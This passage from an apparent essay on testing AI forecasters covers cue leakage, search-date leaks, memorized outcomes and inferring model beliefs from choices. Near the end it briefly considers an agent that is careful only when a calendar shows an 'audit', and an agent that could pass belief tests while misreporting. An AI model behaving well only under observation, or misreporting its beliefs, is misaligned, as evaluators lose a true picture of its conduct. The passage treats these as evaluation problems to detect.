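Later work on the same task showed that it is also a mistake to assume a model uses a cue just because the cue exists. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that simple models could answer from a cue and rewrote the surrounding text so that the correct answer changed. A model that had learned only the cue would have kept giving the old answer, but theirs gave the correct new one on 75% to 90% of the rewritten examples in seven of the eight categories, and on 42% in the other. A broader study, *Measuring and Improving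 Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. The two scores therefore don't settle whether the booking assistant is forecasting strikes. It may be, even if the messages contain a cue that could account for its whole score.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes a control that failed in the same way, which Howe discovered by building a harder control. Howe trained small language models and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. A component that looks back at the previous token (a word or piece of a word) normally forms first. Howe's rule raised an alarm when a measure of this component reached 0.10. The alarm came before induction in all 30 models that acquired it, by a median of 975 training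 steps.

The danger was a false alarm, in which the component forms but induction never follows. To test for this, Howe trained ten more models on the same artificial language with all repetition removed, so that they could not learn induction. Howe expected the component to form anyway and trigger alarms. There were no false alarms, but only because the component did not form. The measure peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, well short of the threshold. In this language, the next token depended only on the current one, so without repetition, looking further back could not improve the models' predictions.

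Howe then built a language in which looking back was useful in its own right and trained ten more models that could not acquire induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten. The earlier result of zero out of ten was correct for the first language, but it could not show whether the rule would give false alarms when the component formed without the ability. Howe fixed the rule by also requiring a sign of induction in the model's behaviour, and false alarms in the new language fell to zero out of ten.

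### If the cues cannot all be listed

A sceptic can further argue that even if the assistant passes a control for detail, it might have used the sender's name, the time of day, or some combination of features that nobody has thought of. Feng and colleagues say that listing every way a model could cheat is infeasible. If forecasting is whatever remains after excluding all the alternatives, then it seems that no set of controls could establish it.

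The cues can also be weak. The formula above implies that a single two-way cue must fit at least 68% of the strikes to produce the assistant's score, even if the assistant always follows it. A careful tester has a fair chance of spotting a cue that strong. But five weaker cues could together produce the same score, though none would look like an explanation by itself. If each fits 60% of the strikes and their errors are independent, an assistant that books according to the majority of the five would be right about 68.3% of the time.

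Removing cues one by one also leaves combinations of cues that a model can exploit. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so no single word gives away the answer, but a model can still memorise the pairs. The pairs can be balanced too, and then longer combinations, but the paper shows that a dataset with every combination balanced contains nothing to learn from. Although the paper is about training data, the same limit applies to forecasting tests. If the messages about strikes that went ahead matched the others on every combination of features, they would also match on pay offers and ballot results, and even the best forecaster would score 50%.

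The history of language datasets gives the sceptic some support. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset from 2018, was filtered to remove questions that a model could solve too easily. Early systems scored 59%, and a stronger model soon reached 86%. The score alone could not show whether the stronger model understood language better or had found cues that the filter missed.

The best reply is that the sceptic is asking for an exhaustive set of hypotheses, which research rarely has. Mayo (2000), a philosopher of science, objects to theories of evidence that require one for this reason. Scientists test a claim against particular rivals. Oliver and colleagues were worried about contamination and had controls that contamination would have spoiled, though they had no list of every way a water sample can give a misleading result.

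A tester can credit the assistant with skill on the same terms, relative to rivals that the tester has named and tested. *Phantom Evidence* similarly recommends that researchers report which alternative any negative control represents, as well as how the control scored. When a clean control is impossible, it suggests using several imperfect ones to see what limit they jointly place on the error. Bots and colleagues add that researchers should specify the expected source and direction of the bias in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient rival afterward.

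In the booking test, the chance-level score on the coin flips can be evidence against a leak from a shared database, but not against detail as an explanation. To test that explanation, the tester would need either a control in which detail also fits the outcome or a comparison of the strikes where detail pointed to the correct outcome with those where it did not.

The reply supports only the claim that the assistant is more accurate than these rival explanations can account for. That is weaker than the claim that it forecasts, and a rival explanation proposed later could still account for the accuracy. How much this matters depends on how the test items were produced. If the tester copied the messages unedited from travellers' inboxes on the day they arrived, there were few opportunities to introduce an accidental cue. If the tester wrote them afterwards from press archives, many more rival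 explanations are plausible, and passing a few controls should count for less as evidence of forecasting skill.

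## Cues that real events carry and coin flips lack

A tester who writes the strike messages from press archives usually already knows how each dispute ended, which can affect which disputes the tester picks and how the messages describe them. A model can also find a real event's outcome through a web search, recall it from memory, or pick it up in other ways that have little to do with forecasting. A coin flip whose result stays private provides almost none of these cues.

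### Questions written after the event

Many recent forecasting tests take their questions from the news. A language model reads an article about an event and writes a question that someone could have asked beforehand, taking the answer from the article. This produces thousands of questions quickly, and nobody has to wait for the outcomes. However, newspapers report school closures far more often than they report schools staying open, so the questions over-represent things that happened.

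The questions can also be oddly specific. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues cite one that asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A forecaster in October should have called this extremely unlikely, but the answer is yes, because nobody would have written the question unless a body had been found. They estimate, subjectively, that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. A system that detects where such questions come from can answer yes to any that are unusually specific.

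To see how far cues like this could go, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer the questions from their text alone, without news articles. The model predated the events. They balanced the yes and no answers so that always giving the same answer would score 50%, and they used earlier questions for training and later ones for testing. DeBERTa got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right. On four-option questions from the same dataset, where guessing scores 25%, it scored up to 80%. They then rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model and better instructions, and DeBERTa still scored 55% on the four-option questions.

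DeBERTa did much worse on questions from forecasting sites, where people normally write the question before the event. It scored 55% on Metaculus, where people publish forecasts, and 59% on Manifold, where they bet with play money. The difference suggests much of its success on the news questions came from the way they were written. Paleka and colleagues believe it was only picking up easy shortcuts. Besides odd wording, these may include how often each kind of question ends in yes, which a model can learn from past questions.

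Sometimes the question contains its own answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles, with explicit instructions not to reveal the answers. These were open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. After a second model had picked the best question from each article, over 40% of the chosen questions still contained the exact text of the answer. Rewriting or rejecting questions dealt with about 90% of these cases, and a text search removed the rest. (A text search can't catch a hint that uses different words.)

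Chandak and colleagues also trained a model on 30,000 of the questions before any filtering, and it became worse at forecasting. Training on 30,000 questions after the removal step improved its forecasting. They suggest the first model may have learned shortcuts, which would have been useless on questions that didn't give the answer away.

Even with neutral wording, the choice of questions can make forecasting look easier than it is. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that decides whether a question is worth asking. The instructions define a good question as one where further research should change the forecast, and give a coin flip as an example of a bad one. This rule is sensible for a forecasting test, but it means the real events have passed a filter that would have rejected every coin-flip control.

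A filter that uses the outcome is more of a concern. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a test from settled questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events. The systems in the test could read old Reddit posts, so they kept only the questions that Reddit had covered well. Their measure of coverage depended on how strongly the earlier posts supported the side that turned out to be right. The filter may therefore have favoured events that Reddit users saw coming, and a system that believed whatever it read there would score better on those events than on others.

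Private coin flips have none of these problems if the tester settles the wording before flipping the coin. No newspaper reports the result, and nobody includes a flip in the test because of how it landed. Published draws, such as lotteries, can have the same problem as other news. A newspaper is more likely to write about a lottery if the same numbers come up two weeks running, so questions written from lottery stories would make such coincidences look common.

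### Questions that can have only one answer by now

Testing a system on past events, known as backtesting, requires questions that can already be graded, and occasionally this requirement reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester could use this question in 2025 because she had died in 2022. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so nobody could have graded the question as a yes by 2025. A system that knows the test year can therefore answer no without knowing anything about her health or death. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, call the problem logical leakage.

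Questions with a distant deadline can reveal a yes answer in the same way. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve to yes as soon as a war begins, but it can't resolve to no until 2036. If it appears in a set of resolved questions before then, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found this question in a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of that dataset had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In another dataset, with all questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

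These shares are far below 36%, the share of answers the booking assistant would have to deduce to reach 68% if it guessed the rest. Deducing 10% would give it only 55% on average. Still, both shares are minimums, and the advantage from deduction adds to any gain from other cues.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers. The strike questions in the booking test meet this condition because each strike has a fixed date. They would fail it if the tester asked in June whether a union would strike before the end of the year and used only the cases already settled.

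Coin flips also meet the condition, whether private or published. A result of heads would become known at the same time as a result of tails, so the fact that someone can grade the toss is not evidence of how it landed.

### Searches that return later pages

If a system can search the web during a backtest, the tester has to hide everything that appeared after the forecast date. Many testers rely on a search engine's date filter for this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well such filters work on 393 settled questions from Metaculus. They had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each question, limited Google's results to pages from before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model graded every page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cutoff) to 4 (the answer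 itself).

About a third of the 38,879 pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a major clue to the outcome, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo, another search engine, these figures were 81% and 55%. The model's grades were reasonably close to human judgement. They matched the human grades on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

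Later information can get past the filters. For a question about North Korean missiles with a cutoff in 2021, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but whose owners kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to a story about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help, because one page that gave 2020 as its last update also mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war.

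Leaks were more common for older questions, probably because there had been more time for their pages to change. Later information appeared in 46% of the Google pages for questions that opened in 2021, compared with 27% for those that opened in 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped. They gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of the Google pages and asked it to forecast the answers to 93 yes/no questions from 2025, which was after its training data ended.

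| Pages the model could read | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a major clue or the answer | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 0.129 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the model showed a great deal of skill with the leaks but almost none without them. It did slightly worse with only the pages that gave answers, perhaps because the pages with major clues had helped it interpret them. The average inflation in a normal backtest is probably smaller, because all 93 questions here had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model read the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that a search would also return.

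Removing every page with later information might still not be enough, because search engines use present-day knowledge to rank old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which most people outside China heard of only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They strongly suspect, but can't prove, that later events caused this ranking. In the booking test, a search about an old pay dispute might favour pages about the disputes that led to memorable strikes.

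A safer method is to search a fixed archive. Ye and colleagues used about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, saved month by month, and gave the system only those written before the forecast date. Reading them improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, and the largest relative improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179. Old pages can help a forecaster, although the clean pages in the Google experiment made almost no difference. Timing is one likely reason. Ye and colleagues set the forecast date one day before betting closed, when people had more to discuss, while El Lahib and colleagues used the date when the question opened. The choice of well-covered events may also have contributed.

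No web page reports private coin flips, so they can't reveal leaks through a faulty date filter. Such a filter could return reports of a published draw, just as it returns news of a strike.

### Outcomes the model remembers

A language model may remember an event that took place before its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Testers sometimes try to avoid this by telling the model to forecast as if it were an earlier date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that works. They gave nine models 201 Metaculus questions that had resolved before every model's cutoff and up to 276 that resolved after all the cutoffs, and told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the models could follow this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

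Models did much better on questions whose outcomes they could have seen in training. In their main illustration, Li and colleagues give Brier scores of 0.11 for models that could use their memory freely, 0.13 for models told to ignore it, and 0.26 for models that could not have known the outcome. Their averages by model type show a smaller gap between the last two conditions, 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length. Overall, telling models to ignore their memory removed only 48% of the advantage it gave them.

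Asking the models to reason step by step before answering left gaps of about the same size. It also made the problem harder for testers to find by checking the reasoning for leaks, because over 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after January 2023.

Two checks count against the explanation that the later questions were simply harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so they found the two groups about equally difficult. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the stronger forecaster in general.

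Models also memorize outcomes that almost nobody could have predicted. Whether the stock market rises or falls on a particular day is close to a coin flip. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on particular dates. Its answers implied the right direction on 80.6% of 8,488 trading days before its cutoff, but on only 45.7% of the 292 days after the cutoff for which it gave an answer. No known forecasting method gets the market's daily direction right four times out of five, so the accuracy before the cutoff almost certainly comes from memorization.

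A model may be able to work out what a question is about even when the identifying details are hidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company's name, figures, places and dates from an investor presentation. GPT-4o still identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, and gave the correct quarter and year.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) flagged a question as probably leaked if three models all gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. This rule flagged 154 of 568 questions (27.1%). It also flags questions that were simply easy, and it misses those where a model's memory moved its forecast only part of the way, so the true share of leaked questions could be higher or lower.

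Testers can avoid most of the problem by using only events from after the model's cutoff, but the official date is not always reliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. Its first response was that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues regard the model's release date as a safer limit, since developers rarely change a model's internals after release.

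Private coin flips can't reveal this kind of memory either, though published draws can, as the stock market results suggest. But a chance-level score on published draws is weak evidence against memory of the strikes if the strikes received much more coverage.

### Knowing how often this kind of event happens

A system can also do well without any information about the individual event if it knows how often events of that kind occur. Suppose half the questions in a test come from a category where the answer is yes 90% of the time, and half from a category where it is yes 10% of the time. A system that states 90% for every question in the first category has an expected Brier score of

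0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

Forecasting 10% for every question in the second category also gives a score of 0.09, because the calculation is the same with yes and no swapped. The overall score is therefore 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Picking the more likely answer each time would give an accuracy of 90%. But the system assigns the same probability to every question in a category, so its forecasts don't distinguish the events in that category that will happen from those that won't.

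Forecasters often turn a Brier score into a skill score, which compares it with the score of some simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the reference gets 0. If the reference is a constant forecast of 50%, the system in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, which looks excellent. If the reference is the rate for each category, its skill is 1 − 0.09/0.09 = 0.

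Half the answers in this test are already yes, so checking for that balance would not reveal the problem. The booking assistant could have reached its score in the same way. Suppose 200 of the 400 possible strikes involved unions that usually go through with them, and 136 of those went ahead. The other 200 involved unions that usually settle, and 64 of those went ahead while 136 did not, which keeps the total at 200 strikes. Booking coaches for the first group and trains for the second would be right 136 + 136 = 272 times, or 68%. Knowing unions' habits is useful to a traveller and may deserve some credit as forecasting, but it doesn't show that the assistant can judge how a particular dispute will end.

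*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates this problem in weather forecasting with an imaginary planet that has two small islands. The daily temperature on each island varies at random around a fixed average, which is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras generated forecasts for each island by drawing random temperatures from that island's usual range, independently of the actual weather.

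These forecasts should have shown no skill. But when Hamill and Juras put both islands into one calculation, three standard measures showed skill, and more of it as the islands' climates moved further apart. The reference forecast was the average for both islands, a 50% chance of a temperature above zero. If each island's average is one standard deviation from zero, the true chances are about 84% and 16%. Forecasting those chances gives a Brier score of about 0.13, which looks skilful compared with the reference score of 0.25.

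Pooling can distort the results for real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States on a scale where perfect forecasts get 1 and random ones get 0. The pooled score for the whole country was about 0.415. When they divided the country into six groups by how often it rained heavily and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28. The forecasts did have skill, but the pooled score was higher mainly because it gave extra weight to wetter places, where the forecasts were better.

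They recommend scoring each group separately where there is enough data, or changing the question so that the event is equally common in every group. On the islands, a tester could ask whether each island's temperature will be above its own median, which happens half the time on both. Forecasts based only on the climate would then score no better than chance.

Yes and no outcomes are often unevenly split in tests of language models. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 settled yes/no questions from Polymarket, of which 2,851 had ended in no, so always answering no would have been right 83% of the time. Always stating a 17% chance of yes would have given a Brier score of about 0.14. They reduced the set to 106 questions that ended in yes and 110 that ended in no. That removed the advantage of always saying no, but a system could still gain from knowing that yes was more common in, say, sport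 than in politics.

Every fair coin flip has a 50% chance of heads, so knowing that rate gives a system no advantage in predicting flips, whether they are private or published.

### Which channels each kind of draw shares

The table shows which channels could also affect the controls, assuming fair draws. For comparison, it includes a leak from the test software.

| Channel | Shared by a private draw? | Shared by a published draw? |
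|---|---|---|
| Outcomes stored where the system can read them | Yes, if the tester draws first and stores the results in the same place | Yes, if the tester stores the results in the same place |
| Wording and selection | No, unless the tester writes or chooses items after seeing the results | Only if the items come from later reports or the tester knows the results |
| Logical leakage | No | No |
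| Web search | No | Yes, if web pages report the result |
| Model memory | No | Yes, if the result appeared often enough in the training data |
| Category base rates | No | No |

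## When using a cue counts as forecasting

All forecasting relies on correlations. Someone who expects a rail strike because the talks have collapsed relies on the fact that strikes often follow failed talks. The cue-following assistant relies on the fact that, in the tester's messages, strikes often follow a detailed request. Most people would call the first case forecasting and hesitate over the second, but it is hard to say exactly why.

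Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it arises by chance, or because a third factor drives both things and neither causes the other. A spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction, so the label doesn't settle whether using it counts as forecasting. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The brightness doesn't affect the tides, but someone who measured it could predict them reasonably well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 appealed to causation. The most common objection, made in 126 papers, was that a correlation would fail on new data. Another, made in 104, was that it was irrelevant to the task.

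When people call something evidence and not just a cue, they mostly mean that it was available before the event, that its correlation with the outcome would hold outside the test, and that it bears on the event's causes or on other people's knowledge of those causes.

### What each criterion lets through

Availability before the event is the easiest condition to check. It rules out a news story from the day after the strike, and any detail that a tester added to the messages knowing which strikes had gone ahead. But it also admits cues whose use shouldn't count as forecasting. Suppose the tester takes some of the strikes from the website of a small union that deletes its page on a dispute whenever it calls a strike off. The tester will find there only strikes that went ahead, so in the test the union's name will show that the strike went ahead, even though everyone knew the name beforehand.

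Requiring the correlation to hold outside the test deals with that case, because real travellers also face the strikes that this union calls off. But it is hard to decide what counts as outside. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every possible condition, so requiring one to do so would make all correlations spurious. They found that researchers rarely specify which conditions they mean.

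One example is a model that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on patients before the X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped the model estimate how common pneumonia was likely to be at each hospital. This cue might keep working for new patients at these hospitals but fail at a fourth.

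A pay offer bears on the causes of a strike, and a journalist's report can pass on what someone else knows about those causes. The brightness of the night also meets this criterion, because it is related to the moon's phase, which affects the tides. Knowing the connection also helps a forecaster see when a correlation will fail, for example if the harbour installs floodlights, which brighten the night without changing the tides. However, people can invent a causal story for almost any correlation once they have seen it, so a cue can too easily appear to meet this criterion.

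### Hard cases

The criteria agree about failed talks and leaked results. Other cases are less clear.

| What the assistant relies on | Available beforehand? | Holds outside the test? | Bears on causes, or on others' knowledge of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often this union's strikes go ahead | Yes | While the union's habits last | Yes, in a general way |
| A market price | Yes | Where a market exists | Yes, through the traders |
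| A negotiator's tone of voice | Yes | With negotiators whose voices give them away | Yes |
| Detail that a tester added after the result | No | No | No |
| Detail from a published strike timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rule that nobody can explain | Yes | So far | Unknown |

A category base rate meets all three criteria, so it is evidence, though about the union and not about the particular dispute. The metal token has the same limitation, because it may provide accurate information about the hospital when a doctor wants to know about the patient's lungs.

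A system that copies a market price may be accurate, and a traveller could sensibly rely on it, but the traders did the forecasting. To earn credit of its own, the system would have to be more accurate than the price. In the tests described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the prompts included market data, and most models' forecasts stayed close to the market's, though they were usually a little less extreme. How to treat market prices is also in dispute on ForecastBench.

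The tone of voice resembles the cues used by Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was actually responding to small movements by people who knew the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses the case to warn AI researchers that people readily attribute beliefs to animals and machines that behave a little like them. Hans's ability to read his questioners was real, but it worked only when they knew the answer.

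An assistant can use the strain in a union negotiator's voice to forecast the outcome of the talks. The strain is evidence because the negotiator knows how the talks are going. If the assistant hears the same strain in the voice of a tester who has already looked up the result, the strain is a leak, even though the assistant uses it in the same way.

Detail in a message raises the same problem. It may come from the tester's writing habits, from a timetable the union has published, or from travellers who write more when they are worried, perhaps because their colleagues at the station have been talking. In the last case, the detail reflects other people's knowledge and should still help in real use. An assistant that books the coach after every detailed message behaves identically in all three cases, so the tester can't tell whether it is using evidence or an accidental cue by inspecting the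 assistant alone, without finding out where the messages came from.

Suppose that for ten years, strikes announced on a Tuesday have gone ahead more often than others, and nobody knows why. A forecaster would know the day of the announcement in time to use it. Whether using this unexplained rule counts as forecasting depends on what a forecast is for.

### Accuracy in use, or a representation of the event

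One position counts any method that stays accurate in use as forecasting. By this standard the Tuesday rule qualifies, because it helps the traveller arrive. Requiring an explanation would also rule out much human expertise, since an experienced negotiator may sense a strike coming without being able to say how. This position gives the tester a clear procedure, which is to try the system on new events of the kind it will meet and count the successes.

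Its weakness is the word "stays", because the Tuesday rule may depend on one union official who likes to announce serious strikes early in the week, and it would stop working when that official retires. No one could foresee that failure from the rule's ten years of successes. A defender can reply that well-understood methods fail too, and that a long record under varied conditions is the best protection available for either kind of method.

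The other position requires the system to represent the event and respond to evidence about it. For example, the system has to represent the strike going ahead and use that representation to choose a ticket. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should be accurate, coherent with the system's other beliefs, uniform across subjects, and used by the system. A state can meet these requirements to different degrees.

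The argument for this position is that a system that represents an event can adapt when a familiar cue stops working. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A capable reporter that learns of the fault will work out the wind from its other measurements and from what is normal for the place, while a system that has only learned to repeat the gauge will report no wind even in a gale.

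But representations are hard to verify. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a system that reports its own beliefs. Such training may instead produce a system that predicts what its evaluators will mark as correct, even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training. Their theorem concerns training, but a tester faces a similar ambiguity. An assistant could be predicting which strikes the tester's archive lists as having gone ahead, rather than which strikes actually did, and the two would look the same unless the archive contained an error.

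Herrmann and Levinstein also concede that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. People long explained one another's behaviour by beliefs while knowing very little about what was happening in anyone's head. Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside language models partly because the models' behaviour provided so little evidence. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now that models book travel and carry out long tasks.

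The choice between the positions matters to a safety tester. Suppose the tester fears that an agent behaves well only when it expects an audit, and finds that it is more careful on days when the shared calendar has an entry marked "audit". If accuracy in use is the standard, the agent anticipates audits, provided that such entries also appear in its normal work. It will then be careless on days without such an entry, whatever its internal process. If the entries appear only in the test, the tester has no reason to worry yet.

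A tester who requires the agent to represent the audit would also test whether it responds to other signs, such as an auditor's hotel booking or a request for last year's accounts. Hiding the calendar entry solves the problem if the agent responds only to that entry, but an agent that represents the audit will find other signs. The agent's record in normal use therefore shows whether there is a danger, and changing the evidence helps show how to remove it.

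### Preferences that look like predictions

An indirect test adds a further difficulty, because a system can choose the right ticket without expecting anything. Economists have long had the same problem inferring people's beliefs from their choices. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If she values money equally in either case, she must believe there is a 10% chance that he stays paralysed. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If she values it twice as much in that case, the same choice implies a chance of 18%, so her choice alone can't show which probability she believes.

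Tsakas avoids this problem by having her bet on a different question. Suppose her husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and she bets on which he got. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which it was, so her bets reveal her beliefs. Suppose she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and 20% if he didn't. This implies that she puts his chance of recovery at 90% on the drug and 60% on the placebo. The method still needs an assumption about what she cares about, but a more plausible one.

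In the booking test, an assistant that considers being caught by a strike three times as bad as taking the coach needlessly should book the coach whenever it puts the chance of a strike above 25%. Booking the coach would then not mean that it thinks a strike is likely. A fixed preference like this can't produce 272 fitting bookings by itself, but a preference that varies with the message can. For example, if the assistant has learned to avoid one railway because its trains run late, and that railway has most of the strikes, the assistant's coach bookings will fit the strikes even if it has never considered whether a strike will happen.

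Yamin and colleagues address this problem. If an agent's preferences may depend on everything it reads, any behaviour can be explained without beliefs by saying that the agent likes doing whatever it does. They remark that observation can't distinguish an agent whose preferences happen to track the truth from an agent with beliefs about it, so they count whatever predicts the truth as part of the belief. This convention is reasonable, but it implies that the assistant that avoids the late-running railway has a belief about strikes.

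### Whether actions reveal more than the stated probability

The main test is whether a stated probability reflects all the relevant information the system has. Suppose the assistant gives 100 strikes a 60% chance each, and 60 of them go ahead. In separate conversations, it books the coach for 60 of the 100 and the train for the other 40. If the stated 60% reflects all the system's information, about 60% of the strikes in each group should go ahead. If instead strikes go ahead for 45 of the 60 coach bookings (75%) and only 15 of the 40 train bookings (37.5%), the bookings contain information that the stated probability left out.

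Yamin and colleagues ran this test with four versions of language models on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, children with a fever, and children who kept crying. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Their decisions carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

To measure how much the decision adds to the stated probability, they trained a simple program to predict the true diagnosis, first from the probability alone and then from both. Including the decision cut the program's squared error by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout, and by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%. For diabetes it averaged 8%, but nearly all of that came from Llama, and including the other models' decisions cut the error by less than 1%.

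A second test checked whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly moved the wrong way in only one, Llama on the fever cases. A system that passes both tests behaves like some reasonable decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to disprove that belief than to proving it, and a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

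The first test doesn't show where the extra information in the decisions came from. Suppose the assistant's bookings followed the detail in the messages but its stated probabilities did not. The bookings would then contain extra information about the strikes in the test, and all of it could come from the tester's writing habits.

A system's actions can also understate its forecasting ability. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but did not act on it, even when mistakes carried severe penalties. An assistant like that might give good probabilities for strikes and still book the train every time. An indirect test would score it at 50% because it would measure only the bookings, not the stated probabilities.

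### One belief behind many decisions

We can't tell a belief about strikes from a preference for coaches by looking at a single booking, but a larger set of decisions can help. In a follow-up from September 2026, Smolin and Wilder asked whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for many different responses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions.

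They assumed a simple link between the belief *z* and each decision:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number α sets how strong the belief must be before the model acts, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. With α = 0 and β = 3, a model that believes the event has a 50% chance acts half the time, and one that believes it has a 70% chance acts 93% of the time.

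Smolin and Wilder then estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The models' stated probabilities were also good measures of the belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that all the other responses gave together. Given *z*, the strongest models' decisions held little further information about the truth.

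They also found that a model's belief depends on the reasoning it happens to write first. In two models, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. This may explain part of the gap that Yamin and colleagues measured, because they took the probability and the decision from separate conversations. The decision could therefore have added information, as a second opinion does, even if the model reported its belief accurately each time.

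Smolin and Wilder connect their method to interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. They don't claim that this view is right, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. They also tested only single choices with all the information in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to an agent in the middle of a long task.

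A tester could adapt the method by asking the booking assistant to make other decisions about the same strikes, such as whether to move a meeting online or reserve a hotel room near the office. If the assistant expects a strike, that should affect all of these decisions, whereas a preference for coaches would affect only the tickets. Consistent decisions are therefore good evidence that the assistant has a belief about strikes. But an assistant that treats detailed messages as a sign of a strike would also move the meeting and reserve the room. Its belief would be consistent in Smolin and Wilder's sense, even though it was based on an accident of how the tester wrote the messages.

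### A cue that is available and a cue that is used

The opposite mistake is to deny a system all credit once someone finds a cue. Srikanth and Rudinger argued against this in 2022, when many researchers dismissed language models because the models' training data contained shortcuts. They compared such a model to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. A person given incomplete examples has to cheat, but one given the complete examples may still learn to do the task properly.

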